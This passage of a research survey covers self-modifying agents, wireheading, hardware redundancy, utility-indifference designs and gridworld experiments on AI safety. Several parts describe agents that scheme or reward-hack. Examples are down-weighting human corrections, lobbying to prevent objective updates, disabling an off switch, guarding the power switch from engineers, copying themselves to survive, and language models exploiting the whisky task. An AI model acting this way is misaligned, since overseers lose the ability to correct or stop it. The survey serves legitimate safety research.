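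In *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) compares the proposal to his own reasons for not becoming a meth addict. He predicts from his model of the world that addiction would stop him caring about his health and his family, and he cares about them now. This reasoning requires both goals about the world and a prediction of how his motives would change. An agent that has such goals but can't predict changes in itself won't use the delusion box, but it may still ruin its utility function by accident.

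Hibbard concedes that the agent needs an accurate model, but says an inaccurate one would cause much simpler failures first, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

If utility is defined by people's values, an agent could also increase it by changing the people. In his later book, Hibbard suggests judging outcomes at one time by the values people hold at a different time. For example, an agent judged by people's current values would gain nothing by making people easier to please in the future.

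### Changes that damage learning

Everitt and colleagues let an agent change its policy or its utility function, but they assume its beliefs about the world stay sound. An agent that can rewrite its code might also change how it learns, and it could then keep its objective but lose the ability to pursue it.

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study agents that change themselves whenever they can prove that the change immediately raises their utility, judged on limited evidence. They ask when such an agent can still learn. They call a family of predictors learnable if a large enough random sample lets the agent get close to the best predictor in the family with high probability, whatever distribution the data come from.

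Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if there is a fixed limit on the capacity of the family of all predictors the agent could reach. They measure capacity by VC dimension, which is the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way.

One example is an agent that labels points on a line as plus or minus according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree 1 can change sign only once, and each extra degree allows one more change. Suppose someone labels 20 points by tossing a coin. With degree 19, the agent can fit all 20 labels, but it will be right only half the time on new points. Each increase in degree fits the existing labels at least as well as the last, so an agent that judges itself by those labels can't tell that it has stopped learning.

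This doesn't mean every self-improving agent will ruin itself. Wang and his coauthors assume a utility function with an explicit bonus for capacity when they prove that an agent would keep raising its capacity without limit. The guarantees also concern the worst case, and the paper acknowledges that large neural networks often learn well despite having far more capacity than such guarantees allow. The theorems also assume random samples from a fixed source, whereas an agent acting in the world affects the data it sees.

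One proposed safeguard has two gates. The agent may adopt a change only if it clearly reduces errors on held-out test data and the new predictors stay within a capacity limit fixed in advance. Suppose the test could misstate any predictor's error rate by up to 3 percentage points, and each change must lower the true error rate by at least 2 points. The measured error rate must then fall by at least 8 points, since the old and new measurements could each be off by 3. If the agent starts with a 30% error rate and the best predictor within the limit has a 10% error rate, the agent can adopt at most ten changes, because each one removes at least 2 of the 20 points between them.

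The gates work only if the agent doesn't alter them. An agent that could raise its utility by exceeding the capacity limit has a reason to weaken the gate, so the gate needs protection, and that protection may itself need protecting. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every change to it to preserve the limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem. Omohundro was pessimistic about such barriers. A system forbidden to edit its own code might build another agent to run the improved version, or write a new layer of software over the old one and edit that.

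Wang, Dorchen and Jin argue in a later paper, *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026), that self-modification can also erode an agent's capacity to learn from correction. They imagine a learner that receives task rewards and human corrections and can edit how strongly it responds to each. If corrections tend to lower its reward, it may gradually reduce their weight. Once it has halved that weight ten times, a correction has about a thousandth of its original effect, but the learner may still do its task well and pass its safety tests.

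A realistic agent might make this edit to protect its goals from its designers. An ignorant agent wouldn't foresee the effect on its later behaviour, but it could make the same edit because of some immediate benefit. Either way, the designers would find out only when they tried to correct the agent.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small experiment on a classification task. They trained one program to a fixed budget and another to more than twice that budget. The two were almost equally accurate, at 91.7% and 91.5%. The gap between loss on new data and loss on training data was 0.030 for the first program and 0.058 for the second. After both received the same corrective training, accuracy on fresh correction examples rose by 0.50 percentage points for the first and 0.44 for the second.

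This is weak evidence that continued self-improvement makes an agent harder to correct. The paper gives a variation of more than 0.3 percentage points for each gain, and the two gains differ by much less than that. The experimenters also decided how long each program trained, so neither program could choose a change that would make it less responsive to correction.

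## Redundant hardware and other design protections

Builders can also protect an agent by giving it spare parts, such as extra processors or extra copies of its objective. Redundancy can correct a fault before the agent detects it. It can also let the agent survive a fault and observe the harm it caused. These aims conflict, because an agent can't learn from a fault it never detects.

### Two votes out of three

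Majority voting is the standard way to hide faults. Three processors each compute the next action, and a simple circuit carries out whichever action at least two of them chose. Suppose the action is a 0 or a 1, and each processor independently gets it wrong with probability 0.01. The vote goes wrong only if two or three processors do, which has a probability of

$$3(0.01)^2(0.99) + (0.01)^3 = 0.000298$$

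This is about 34 times better than a single processor. Now suppose a tenth of each processor's faults come from events that hit all three at once, such as power surges. Engineers call these common-cause failures. A surge has a probability of 0.001, and each processor fails on its own with probability 0.009, so the vote goes wrong with probability

$$0.001 + 0.999\,\big[3(0.009)^2(0.991) + (0.009)^3\big] \approx 0.00124$$

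| Processors | All faults independent | A tenth of faults hit every processor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.000298 | 0.00124 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.00101 |

With surges, adding processors soon stops helping, because the probability of failure can't fall below 0.001. The circuit that counts the votes is a single part, so its faults also add to that probability.

A voting system also needs repairs. If one processor gets stuck on wrong answers and nobody replaces it, a fault in either of the others makes the vote fail. That has a probability of 0.0199, so the machine is about twice as likely to fail as a single processor. The agent gets no warning, because the vote hid the first fault. An agent with three power supplies likewise sees no jump in the clock until the last one fails.

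Processors can also fail together without any single event hitting all of them. Suppose the robot that visits the hot room has three processors and spends a fortieth of its time there. Each processor reverses 40% of its choices in the room and none outside, so its overall fault rate is 0.01. In the room, the vote is wrong 35.2% of the time, so the vote's overall failure rate is 0.0088. An engineer who measured each processor's overall fault rate and assumed independence would expect the vote to fail at a rate of 0.000298.

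### The agent as a common cause

Voting among redundant processors gives no protection against an agent that rewrites its own objective. Suppose the chess program runs on three processors, each with its own copy of the utility function. They run the same code on the same history, so if one computes that the easy utility function is worth installing, the others do too, and all three install it. Their fault rate is almost useless for estimating this risk, because it measures how often a processor departs from its program, and here all three are following it.

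Redundant hardware protects against some accidents but not others. An ignorant agent might type the string of characters that overwrites its utility function. If the string triggers a bug in software that all three processors run, it overwrites all three copies. If it only overheats one memory chip, the other two copies can outvote the damaged one.

Redundant copies of a program are also likely to share mistakes in judgement. In *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, Yampolskiy imagines an agent that predicts the effects of changing its reward function with 99% accuracy. He concludes that a machine making trillions of decisions per second would go astray as soon as someone turned it on. This seems overstated, since few of those decisions would be about self-modification and the agent could turn down doubtful changes. But even 100 such decisions would leave only a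 37% chance of no mistakes. A majority vote among three independent judges with the same accuracy would raise that to 97%, while three copies of one program would leave it at 37% because they would all make the same mistakes.

Omohundro expects advanced systems to make backup copies without being told to. Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, predicts that they will protect their utility functions by replicating them and locking the copies in safe places. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* adds that these systems will use error detection and, since damage is usually local, spread their data over several locations. They may also copy themselves, but each copy would still try to survive because it would be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

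These predictions apply to systems that understand themselves well enough to value their utility functions. AIXI would have no such reason to protect a copy of its utility function, because it plans as if its objective could never change. Its builders could protect a copy instead, but they would need a rule for deciding which version is right when two differ.

Yampolskiy considers a network of connected minds that watch one another. If one began to reward itself for nothing, another that wasn't receiving the extra reward could notice and correct it. This is also an untested conjecture. It works only if the watcher is unaffected, but identical minds with the same reward would all have the same incentive to reward themselves.

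### One agent in several cities

A commenter on *The Problem with AIXI* proposed a form of redundancy that would let the agent observe damage. AIXI would run on several machines in different places, and the machines would share all their data. Each percept would combine what all the machines perceive, with a blank for any sensor that isn't working. If someone destroyed a machine, the agent could no longer see or act in that place, but it would survive and could learn what it had lost. The commenter thought this showed that AIXI could deal reasonably with the possibility of its own death.

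Another commenter asked why the agent would care about losing its building in New York. It would see only black there afterwards, but it could infer from other evidence that the city was carrying on as normal. It might notice that its goals were easier to achieve in cities that still had such a building, but even then it could not distinguish the building from an ally that happened to be helping.

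The first commenter replied that an ally merely behaves helpfully, whereas the agent has fine control over its own machines. If an ally always reported the truth and did whatever the agent asked, the agent should look after it like a part of itself. If losing machines didn't set back the agent's goals, even an agent that understood what it was shouldn't mind losing them.

The agent's caution depends on how its designers calculate the reward. Suppose it has machines in four cities and each makes one Grue per step. If the reward is the total number of new Grues, losing a machine lowers it from 4 to 3. If the reward is the average over working machines, losing one leaves it at 1, so the agent has no reason to protect any particular machine. If one machine makes only 0.2 Grues per step, the average is 0.8, and the agent can raise it to 1 by destroying that machine.

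The agent also has to generalise from losing some machines to losing its last one, which it can never have experienced. Bensinger suspects that AIXI might expect to keep affecting the world in some other way after its body is gone. He compares this with people who believe that partial brain damage impairs the mind but complete destruction frees it.

An agent with several machines can test part of this idea. Once it has lost its machine in New York, it finds that its actions there do nothing, which rules out every program in which destroying a machine frees the agent to act without one. A program in which the agent is freed only when the last machine is destroyed would still fit. But that exception makes the program longer, perhaps by ten bits, which would give it about a thousandth of the weight of a program with the same rule for every city.

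When the agent's reward is the total, the simpler program predicts blanks and zero reward forever after the last machine is gone, and AIXI values that the same as death. Suppose the agent has one machine left, which brings it a reward of 1 per step, and the escape would bring it 4 per step. Destroying the machine is then worth about 0.004 per step, so the agent keeps it. The agent still doesn't believe that it can die, but this error does no harm in this case.

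The agent learns mainly about its sensors and actuators. Every machine has the shared history, so any surviving machine can compute the next action, and losing one never disturbs the agent's choices. Redundancy therefore lets the agent learn what a machine does for its senses, but prevents it from learning that the machine also computes its actions.

The commenter left out the case where someone cuts the links between the machines. The agent would split into more than one agent, and it was unclear whether or how it could learn to behave sensibly. It might even destroy its own communication cables.

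If someone cuts the cable to Paris, the three connected machines receive a blank from it, as if the Paris machine were gone. That gives them a reason to guard cables in future. But the Paris machine is still running, and because it receives three blanks, it acts as if it were the only one left. When the cable is back, the combined record will include actions that the agent wouldn't have chosen if it had known everything now in the record. Hardened AIXI, which recomputes its past choices, would probably conclude that something interferes with its actions when a cable is down, but Trusting AIXI would not.

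### A light that shows disagreement

Builders could combine both kinds of redundancy by letting three processors vote and turning on a light in the agent's view whenever they disagree. None of the works above proves or tests whether the light would expose a button that flips the agent's decision rule, so that it destroys Grues instead of making them. The answer given here is an inference from how the agents work.

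| Processors flipped | What the machine does | Light |
|---|---|---|
| One | Makes a Grue | On |
| Two | Destroys a Grue | On |
| Three | Destroys a Grue | Off |

Trusting AIXI can learn that the button turns on the light, but it has no reason to guard the button, because it expects to keep making Grues whether the light is on or off. The light also can't show which processors are right. When two are flipped, the one that disagrees is the one that still works, and when all three are flipped, the light goes off, as it would after a successful repair.

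Designers could lower the reward whenever the light is on. The agent would then have a reason to guard the button, but it would have the same reason to cut the wire to the light. The pain sensors discussed earlier have this weakness too.

Hardened AIXI could make better use of the light. It can already learn about the button from the Grues it loses, but the light can warn it while the vote still masks the damage. If one processor is permanently flipped and each of the others has a 1% chance of failing at the next step, the vote is about 67 times as likely to be wrong as when all three work. Once the agent has some experience of this pattern, it has a reason to seek a repair while it can still choose well.

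Even trusting AIXI could learn to guard the button if its machine stopped whenever its processors disagreed. Suppose flipping one processor stops the machine for a step while a technician restores it. AIXI couldn't detect the flip without the stop, but now the clock jumps and thieves take some Grues, as in a power cut, and AIXI can learn from that.

But AIXI could also prevent the stops by disabling the circuit that compares the processors. As far as AIXI can tell, this circuit does nothing except make it lose Grues, so its builders would have to put the circuit out of its reach. The circuit also gives no protection if the button flips all the processors at once.

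Even when stopping prevents a wrong action, it interrupts the machine's work. If a machine has two processors that fail independently 1% of the time and stops when they disagree, it stops on about one step in fifty and takes a wrong action on one in 10,000. A machine with three processors that vote never stops, but it takes a wrong action about three times as often. Stopping may suit a robot on a factory floor better than one climbing a ladder.

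### Objectives the agent can't edit

Another way to protect an objective is to keep it where the agent can't change it. Yampolskiy describes Eurisko, a program from the late 1970s that could alter its own heuristics and goals as it looked for discoveries. When its creator, Doug Lenat, left it running overnight, he often found in the morning that it had shut itself off. It had begun to value making no errors as highly as making discoveries, and the easiest way to make no errors was to do nothing. Another time, a rule earned a high rating by searching for highly rated rules and adding itself to the rules credited with proposing them.

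Lenat solved the problem by moving the reward function's code out of the part that Eurisko could modify. Yampolskiy expects similar barriers to work for early systems and for any system less capable than people, but gives three reasons why they might backfire with a superintelligent one. The system may be less capable without access to its reward function. It may break the security or get someone else to. And if it realises that its designers have restricted it, it may try to influence them.

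Omohundro also considers making the system feel nauseous at the thought of editing itself. He expects this to fail for the same reason as other barriers, which is that the system would treat the nausea as another problem to solve.

These objections apply mainly to an agent that understands what it would gain by getting past the barrier. A read-only chip does protect an agent without that understanding from accidents. With such a chip, the chess program could type its unusual string of characters without overwriting anything.

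The chip doesn't protect the function's inputs, such as a display that counts the Grues, or the circuit that uses the function. If a fault in that circuit swaps high values for low ones, the machine will work against its objective even though the objective itself is undamaged.

A less strict version lets the agent change its reward function but restores the original after a fixed time. Yampolskiy objects that the agent could make one temporary change after another. This is a problem if the agent changes the function deliberately, but a reset can limit the damage from an accidental change. Restoring the chess program's old utility function after ten steps raises the true value of the string from 1.6 to about 3.3.

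The reset also restores the old objective without an engineer's help, so hardened AIXI could learn from the accident. An agent that trusted its record would type the string again at the next opportunity.

All these protections work equally well for a bad objective. The table gives what the designers would have to do to correct one.

| Protection | Steps needed to correct the objective |
|---|---|
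| Majority vote | Change at least two copies before the vote restores the old version |
| One agent on several machines | Update every machine, including any that has lost its link |
| Stopping on disagreement | Change every copy while the machine is off |
| Read-only chip | Replace the chip |
| Automatic reset | Change the stored original |

None of this has to be difficult if the agent doesn't interfere. An agent that can't foresee changes to its objective won't resist because of the new objective, but it may still resist the procedure. If it has learned that it gets fewer Grues whenever it is stopped, it may keep the engineers away from the power switch, whatever they plan to do after turning it off.

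### A fixed container with a replaceable objective

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) splits the agent's objective into two parts so that people can correct it. The container reward function is meant to stay the same for the agent's lifetime. It refers to a payload reward function, which sets the agent's current task and which authorised people can replace through an input terminal.

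On its own, this would give the agent a reason to manipulate those people. It might discourage them from uploading a payload that would earn it less, or persuade them to upload one with enormous rewards. Holtman therefore adds a balancing term:

$$R = i(x, x') + V_p - V_i$$

Here $i$ is the current payload and $p$ is the payload one step earlier. $i(x,x')$ is the reward that $i$ gives when the world goes from state $x$ to state $x'$. $V_p$ is the total future reward an agent could expect if it pursued $p$ forever, and $V_i$ is the same for $i$. The last two terms cancel if the payload has not changed, and otherwise they compensate the agent for exactly what it loses from the change.

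Holtman's example is an agent that runs a car factory and can build ten cars per step. At first a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. Then people decide they prefer electric cars and upload a payload in which a petrol car is worth −2. The table gives the rewards over three steps, ignoring discounting.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
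| Update without balancing | 20 | 10 | 10 | 40 |
| Update with balancing | 20 | 10 + 40 − 20 | 10 | 60 |

The agent can also build nine petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying people to delay the update. Without the balancing term, this is worthwhile if the lobbying is effective enough. In 25-step simulations, an agent without the term lobbied, and with enough influence it prevented the update. An agent with the term never lobbied, because it would have lost 2 units by building one car fewer and gained nothing from the delay.

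Holtman proves that the agent always acts as if its current payload will last forever, and calls this "bureaucratic blindness". An agent that can't foresee changes to its objective has a similar blindness, but Holtman builds it in on purpose. The agent may know exactly when the update is coming and still ignore it when planning. In one simulation, it interrupted production just before the update to build petrol-car equipment, which it never used.

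This blindness can also make the agent neglect its hardware. In another simulation, the equipment for electric cars would break beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent maintained it at step 3. The agent was still making petrol cars then, so it skipped the maintenance. After the update and the breakdown, its best option was to do nothing. Holtman fixed this by adding to the first payload a penalty of 10,000 that applied whenever the agent could no longer expect to earn at least 5 units from electric cars. Designers can add similar penalties for the loss of other abilities, but they have to think of those abilities in advance.

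Unlike most protections an agent learns, Holtman's doesn't require practice with harmless faults. A learning agent can be indifferent to who controls the terminal's future signals from the moment it is switched on, because the indifference comes from how the agent calculates rewards rather than what it knows about the world. The proof assumes that the terminal works properly and that its signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. Holtman builds the second assumption into the learning agent's model.

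The balancing term doesn't remove every reason to lobby. In a second version of the factory, people who see the agent still making petrol cars after the update assume that something has broken and disable the petrol equipment. The real agent would switch to electric cars, but $V_p$ is calculated for a hypothetical agent that ignores the update and would therefore lose its equipment. Lobbying beforehand can delay this hypothetical loss and so raise the real agent's compensation. The agent lobbied at some intermediate levels of influence but not at higher ones.

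The agent is indifferent to the signals but not to the parts inside the terminal, which it might take to repair a broken sensor. It might also build other agents that have no terminal. Yampolskiy similarly objects to indifference in general, because an agent could get around it through indirect actions or third parties.

Indifference also means that the agent won't protect its payload from unauthorized or accidental changes. If the public changes its mind and uploads the petrol payload again, the agent will go back to making petrol cars, as Holtman intends. It would be just as indifferent if a thief uploaded a payload at the terminal or a bit flipped in the signal. Holtman recommends combining safety layers that fail in different ways. A majority vote across several signal wires could correct the flipped bit, but it wouldn't stop the thief, because every wire would carry the same signal from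 the terminal.

The container also needs protection. Holtman's earlier work showed that designers can build a self-aware agent whose drive to preserve its goals protects the container but leaves the payload open to change. An agent that can't foresee changes to its objective has no such drive, so its builders would have to protect the container themselves, perhaps with a read-only chip.

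## Experiments on agents and robots that can be altered

In most experiments on learning programs, the environment can't change the learner. A program may lose the game it is playing, but nothing in the game can change its code, so the results don't show whether it would protect that code. In *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, Miles (2021) built small environments that can change the learner.

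An agent in these worlds consists of its sensors, its available actions and a "brain", which is its learning algorithm and everything it has learned. At each step the agent acts, and then the world may change any of these parts, or create or delete whole agents. The reward comes from outside the world through a channel that nothing can alter. The experiments therefore test whether an agent protects its body, memory and decision procedure, but not whether it protects its objective.

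### Whisky, java and soap

The first world is a 10-by-10 grid with a few walls. The agent earns a reward of 1 whenever it reaches a goal, and then returns to its starting point. One cell contains whisky, an idea Miles took from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). After an agent steps on the whisky, it chooses 90% of its actions at random. This effect is permanent, whereas in the older task it ended with each attempt.

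Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation, could not learn to avoid the whisky. A better learning rule would probably not have helped, because the first sip does all the damage. By the time the agent has evidence against whisky, avoiding more of it no longer helps.

Miles then added a cell of "java", which brings the share of random actions back down to 5%. Miles reports that Q-learning then recovered, learning to drink the java and avoid the whisky. A third substance, soap, wipes the agent's table. With soap added, Q-learning failed again, as Armstrong's argument about erased memories would predict.

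The java result is a little surprising. In theory, Q-learning shouldn't teach an agent to avoid a drink that only makes its later actions random, because it values actions as if the agent will always take the best ones afterwards. Luck might explain part of the recovery. An agent that happens to find the java goes back to its usual route, and it will stay sober if that route happens to miss the whisky. The thesis mostly reports curves of total reward, which can't show whether the agent was lucky in this way or learned to avoid whisky.

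### Letting a copy go first

Miles also wrote an algorithm called just-copy-it, which runs Q-learning until it comes to something that would modify it. It then makes a clone, which takes the modification while the original stands still and records the clone's rewards. After 1,000 steps the original deletes the clone and accepts the modification only if the clone's average reward was higher than its own earlier average.

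This usually kept the agent away from the whisky, although in one run the clone that drank it happened to do well and the original followed. The agent also learned to avoid soap permanently, because the soap had wiped only the clone's table. Miles points out that a "bath bomb" that also erased other agents' memories would defeat the method, which would be a common-cause failure.

The length of the trial matters too. The agent accepted several improvements, such as bigger legs that let it move two squares at a time. But it kept refusing a camera that showed everything within several cells, because the extra detail made the clone's table too large to fill in 1,000 steps. A modification that helped for a million steps and then destroyed the agent would pass the trial.

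Another of these worlds is closer to an ordinary computer. It contains a row of files whose lines need sorting, and a simulated user who keeps changing the files. Three of the files are programs. One gives the agent a more efficient sorting method, one takes away its ability to sort, and one wipes the agent's table. Miles compared three agents over 500,000 steps.

| Agent | What happened |
|---|---|
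| Q-learning, able to run files | Ran the program that removed its ability to sort, and stopped earning reward |
| Q-learning, unable to run files | Did fairly well with the less efficient method |
| just-copy-it | Gained the better method and avoided both harmful programs |

The agent that couldn't run files was safe because its builders had removed the dangerous action. A read-only chip similarly protects an objective from accidental changes.

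Just-copy-it learned to protect itself with the help of some built-in self-knowledge. Miles gave it sensors that detect which neighbouring cells would modify it, a way to copy itself and a display of the clone's reward. The ordinary Q-learning agents had none of these. Miles considers the objection that this builds in the answer, and replies that the agent still has to find out whether each modification is good or bad. That is fair, but for AIXI, much of the difficulty is recognising that something will alter the agent at all. Miles suggests that the agent could manage without the special sensors by treating everything unfamiliar as a possible hazard, but it would then spend 1,000 steps on each new kind of object.

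### What the agent does, and what it could have done

Leike and colleagues made a clearer comparison with the original whisky task, testing two versions of the same program that differed in one learning rule. In DeepMind's published code for the tasks, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the agent starts next to the whisky, with a gold coin further along the same row. Reaching the gold earns 50 points and ends the attempt, the whisky earns 5, and every step subtracts 1.

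Walking around the whisky takes six steps and scores 44. Walking straight through it takes four steps and would score 51 if the agent stayed in control, but after the drink 90% of its actions are random. Since some random moves happen to be right, the agent makes the move it intends about 32.5% of the time, which gives it only about a 3% chance of making the three remaining moves without a mistake. Drinking scores higher than the detour only if the agent reaches the gold within ten steps in total.

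The program was Rainbow, a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Leike and colleagues trained it for a million steps from each of 20 random starting points, and dropped the worst quarter of the runs. Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with the usual Q-learning rule, but learned to walk around it when trained with the Sarsa rule.

Q-learning values drinking at 51, as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Sarsa's estimate includes the random moves the agent made, so it falls to what a drunk agent earns. Langlois and Everitt's later proofs about action corruption explain this difference.

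Even a few steps of real behaviour can be enough to teach an agent to avoid the whisky. Rainbow can add up the rewards from several actual steps before it estimates the remaining reward, and with three steps it learned quickly. The experimenters had to cut this to one step to get a clean comparison.

Neither version of Rainbow had a self-model, so the result supports the view that an agent can learn to avoid a change to its own decision-making by keeping track of how well it actually performs. But the experiment made this much easier than it would be outside the grid. The agent could perceive whether it had drunk the whisky, and it started every attempt sober, with its learning intact, which an agent in Miles's first world could not do.

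Learning from real behaviour also has a drawback. In another task, the path to the goal crosses an off switch, a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the attempt ends. A button off the path disables the switch, but the designers want the agent to leave the button alone. They tested Rainbow and A2C, a program that learns from the results of its own current policy.

| Task | Rainbow with Q-learning | A program that learns from its own behaviour |
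|---|---|---|
| Whisky | Drinks it | Rainbow with Sarsa walks around it |
| Off switch | Ignores the button | A2C presses the button |

Rainbow ignored the button because it valued the freezing cell as if it could always take the best action there and keep walking. It did so only after the experimenters made it record the action the switch had forced on it instead of the one it had chosen. Trusting AIXI keeps its record the same way. Neither rule produces an agent that both avoids the whisky and leaves the button alone, which is what most designers would want.

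Two more of these tasks test points from earlier sections. In one, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can stand in a cell where a bucket over its head makes them all look watered. Both A2C and Rainbow learned to use the bucket, as one would expect from Ring and Orseau's argument about the delusion box. In the other, a robot has to cross an island without entering the water, which breaks it. Both programs found a good route, but only after steering the robot into the water more than 100 times. The simulation replaced the robot each time and kept what the program had learned.

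### Robots that recover from injury

Some physical robots can keep working after damage. *Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes an early example. A four-legged robot inferred the structure of its own body from how its sensors responded to its movements, and used this model to plan how to walk. When the experimenters removed part of a leg, the robot revised the model and found a different gait.

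The six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2015) responded to injury by trial and error, without trying to diagnose it. It tried gaits from a large collection prepared in advance and used the result of each trial to choose the next. It adapted to five kinds of damage, including missing legs, in less than two minutes.

The collection of gaits came from a simulation of the undamaged robot, so the robot began with a great deal of information about its body. The result therefore doesn't show that trial and error works just as well without a model. The 2006 robot modelled its legs and joints but not the processor that chose its movements. Neither robot had a self-model in the sense that matters for the anvil problem.

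Recovering from damage is also a different skill from avoiding it. The experimenters decided when to break the robots, and the robots could do nothing to prevent it. To avoid damage, a robot has to connect it with what happened beforehand and expect to lose enough from it to make avoiding it worthwhile.

Quick recovery makes that loss smaller, so it may also give a robot less reason to be careful. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit of reward per minute, and a short cut over rubble saves it five minutes but breaks a leg. If it needs two minutes to adapt and then works as fast as before, it gains three units and will learn to take the short cut. If it can work at only 90% of its old speed after adapting, the gain is gone after half an hour, and whether the robot protects its leg depends on how far ahead it plans.

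### Language models

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave the whisky task to four large language models. They showed the models the grid as text, without explaining the symbols or training them on the task. The average scores ranged from 43.8 to 47.9, and Çağatan and Zhao describe the task as nearly solved.

The scores suggest otherwise. A sober agent can't earn more than 44 in the standard layout, and three of the four models averaged more than that. GPT-5-mini had the highest average, 47.9, which it would reach by drinking the whisky and walking straight to the gold in about 55% of its attempts and taking the perfect detour in the rest. DeepMind's code makes moves random only for human players, so an artificial agent's own program has to do this for the agent. Probably nobody added this step for the language models, so the whisky just gave them 5 extra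 points.

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) randomised 90% of an agent's moves after it drank whisky. The instructions to the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, described the whisky as an item worth 5 points and did not mention this effect. With fixed instructions, both models still drank it at every attempt in the final round and typically earned 1 point. Gallego then let each model review its rewards after each round of three attempts and rewrite its own instructions. Both switched to the detour around the whisky after one round and scored about 44.

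This agrees with the Sarsa result, since the models changed their plans after seeing what those plans led to. The test was small, with three runs for each model and method, and the agent began every attempt sober. The off-switch task also gave much the same result as in 2017. Claude pressed the button when it learned from reward alone, and stopped pressing it when Gallego added a warning after each unsafe step.

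Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models on the island task. Those with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters learned to walk into the water. They seem to have mistaken it for the goal, since reaching either one ends the attempt. Each step also carries a reward of −1, so drowning at once loses less than wandering around without finding the goal. Martin, Everitt and Hutter's analysis of negative rewards predicts the same preference for destruction. One run of a 14-billion-parameter model learned to reach the goal, but other runs did not.

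These experiments can't settle whether an agent without a self-model could learn to protect itself, because a language model already has one from learning on text in which people discuss computers, power cuts and the training of AI systems. According to *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, language models sometimes consider how their behaviour will affect their successors when they act, and sometimes describe those successors as future versions of themselves. AIXI, by contrast, has no hypothesis in which training changes how it chooses actions.

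A language model's general knowledge of computers doesn't guarantee caution in a particular case, as the whisky example shows. But because of that knowledge, when a model protects itself, experimenters can't easily tell whether it learned to do so from its own experience or from the text it was trained on.

It is also unclear how much language models can reveal about AIXI. In *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, Wyeth (2026) sees a real resemblance, because training on text produces something close to a black-box predictor and later training rewards success. But the later training shapes behaviour directly, without an explicit plan that anyone can inspect. In the discussion below the essay, Wyeth says that results about AIXI will hold for real systems only in the limit, "at best".

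AIXI Labs, a safety organisation that Wyeth helped start, expects agents that keep learning over long periods to become more like some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. It accepts that this claim needs a more rigorous argument. Its open questions include how to model embedded agents that reason about themselves as they improve. One commenter on the announcement thought it plausible that theorists could define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but saw little reason to think today's training methods produce such a series.
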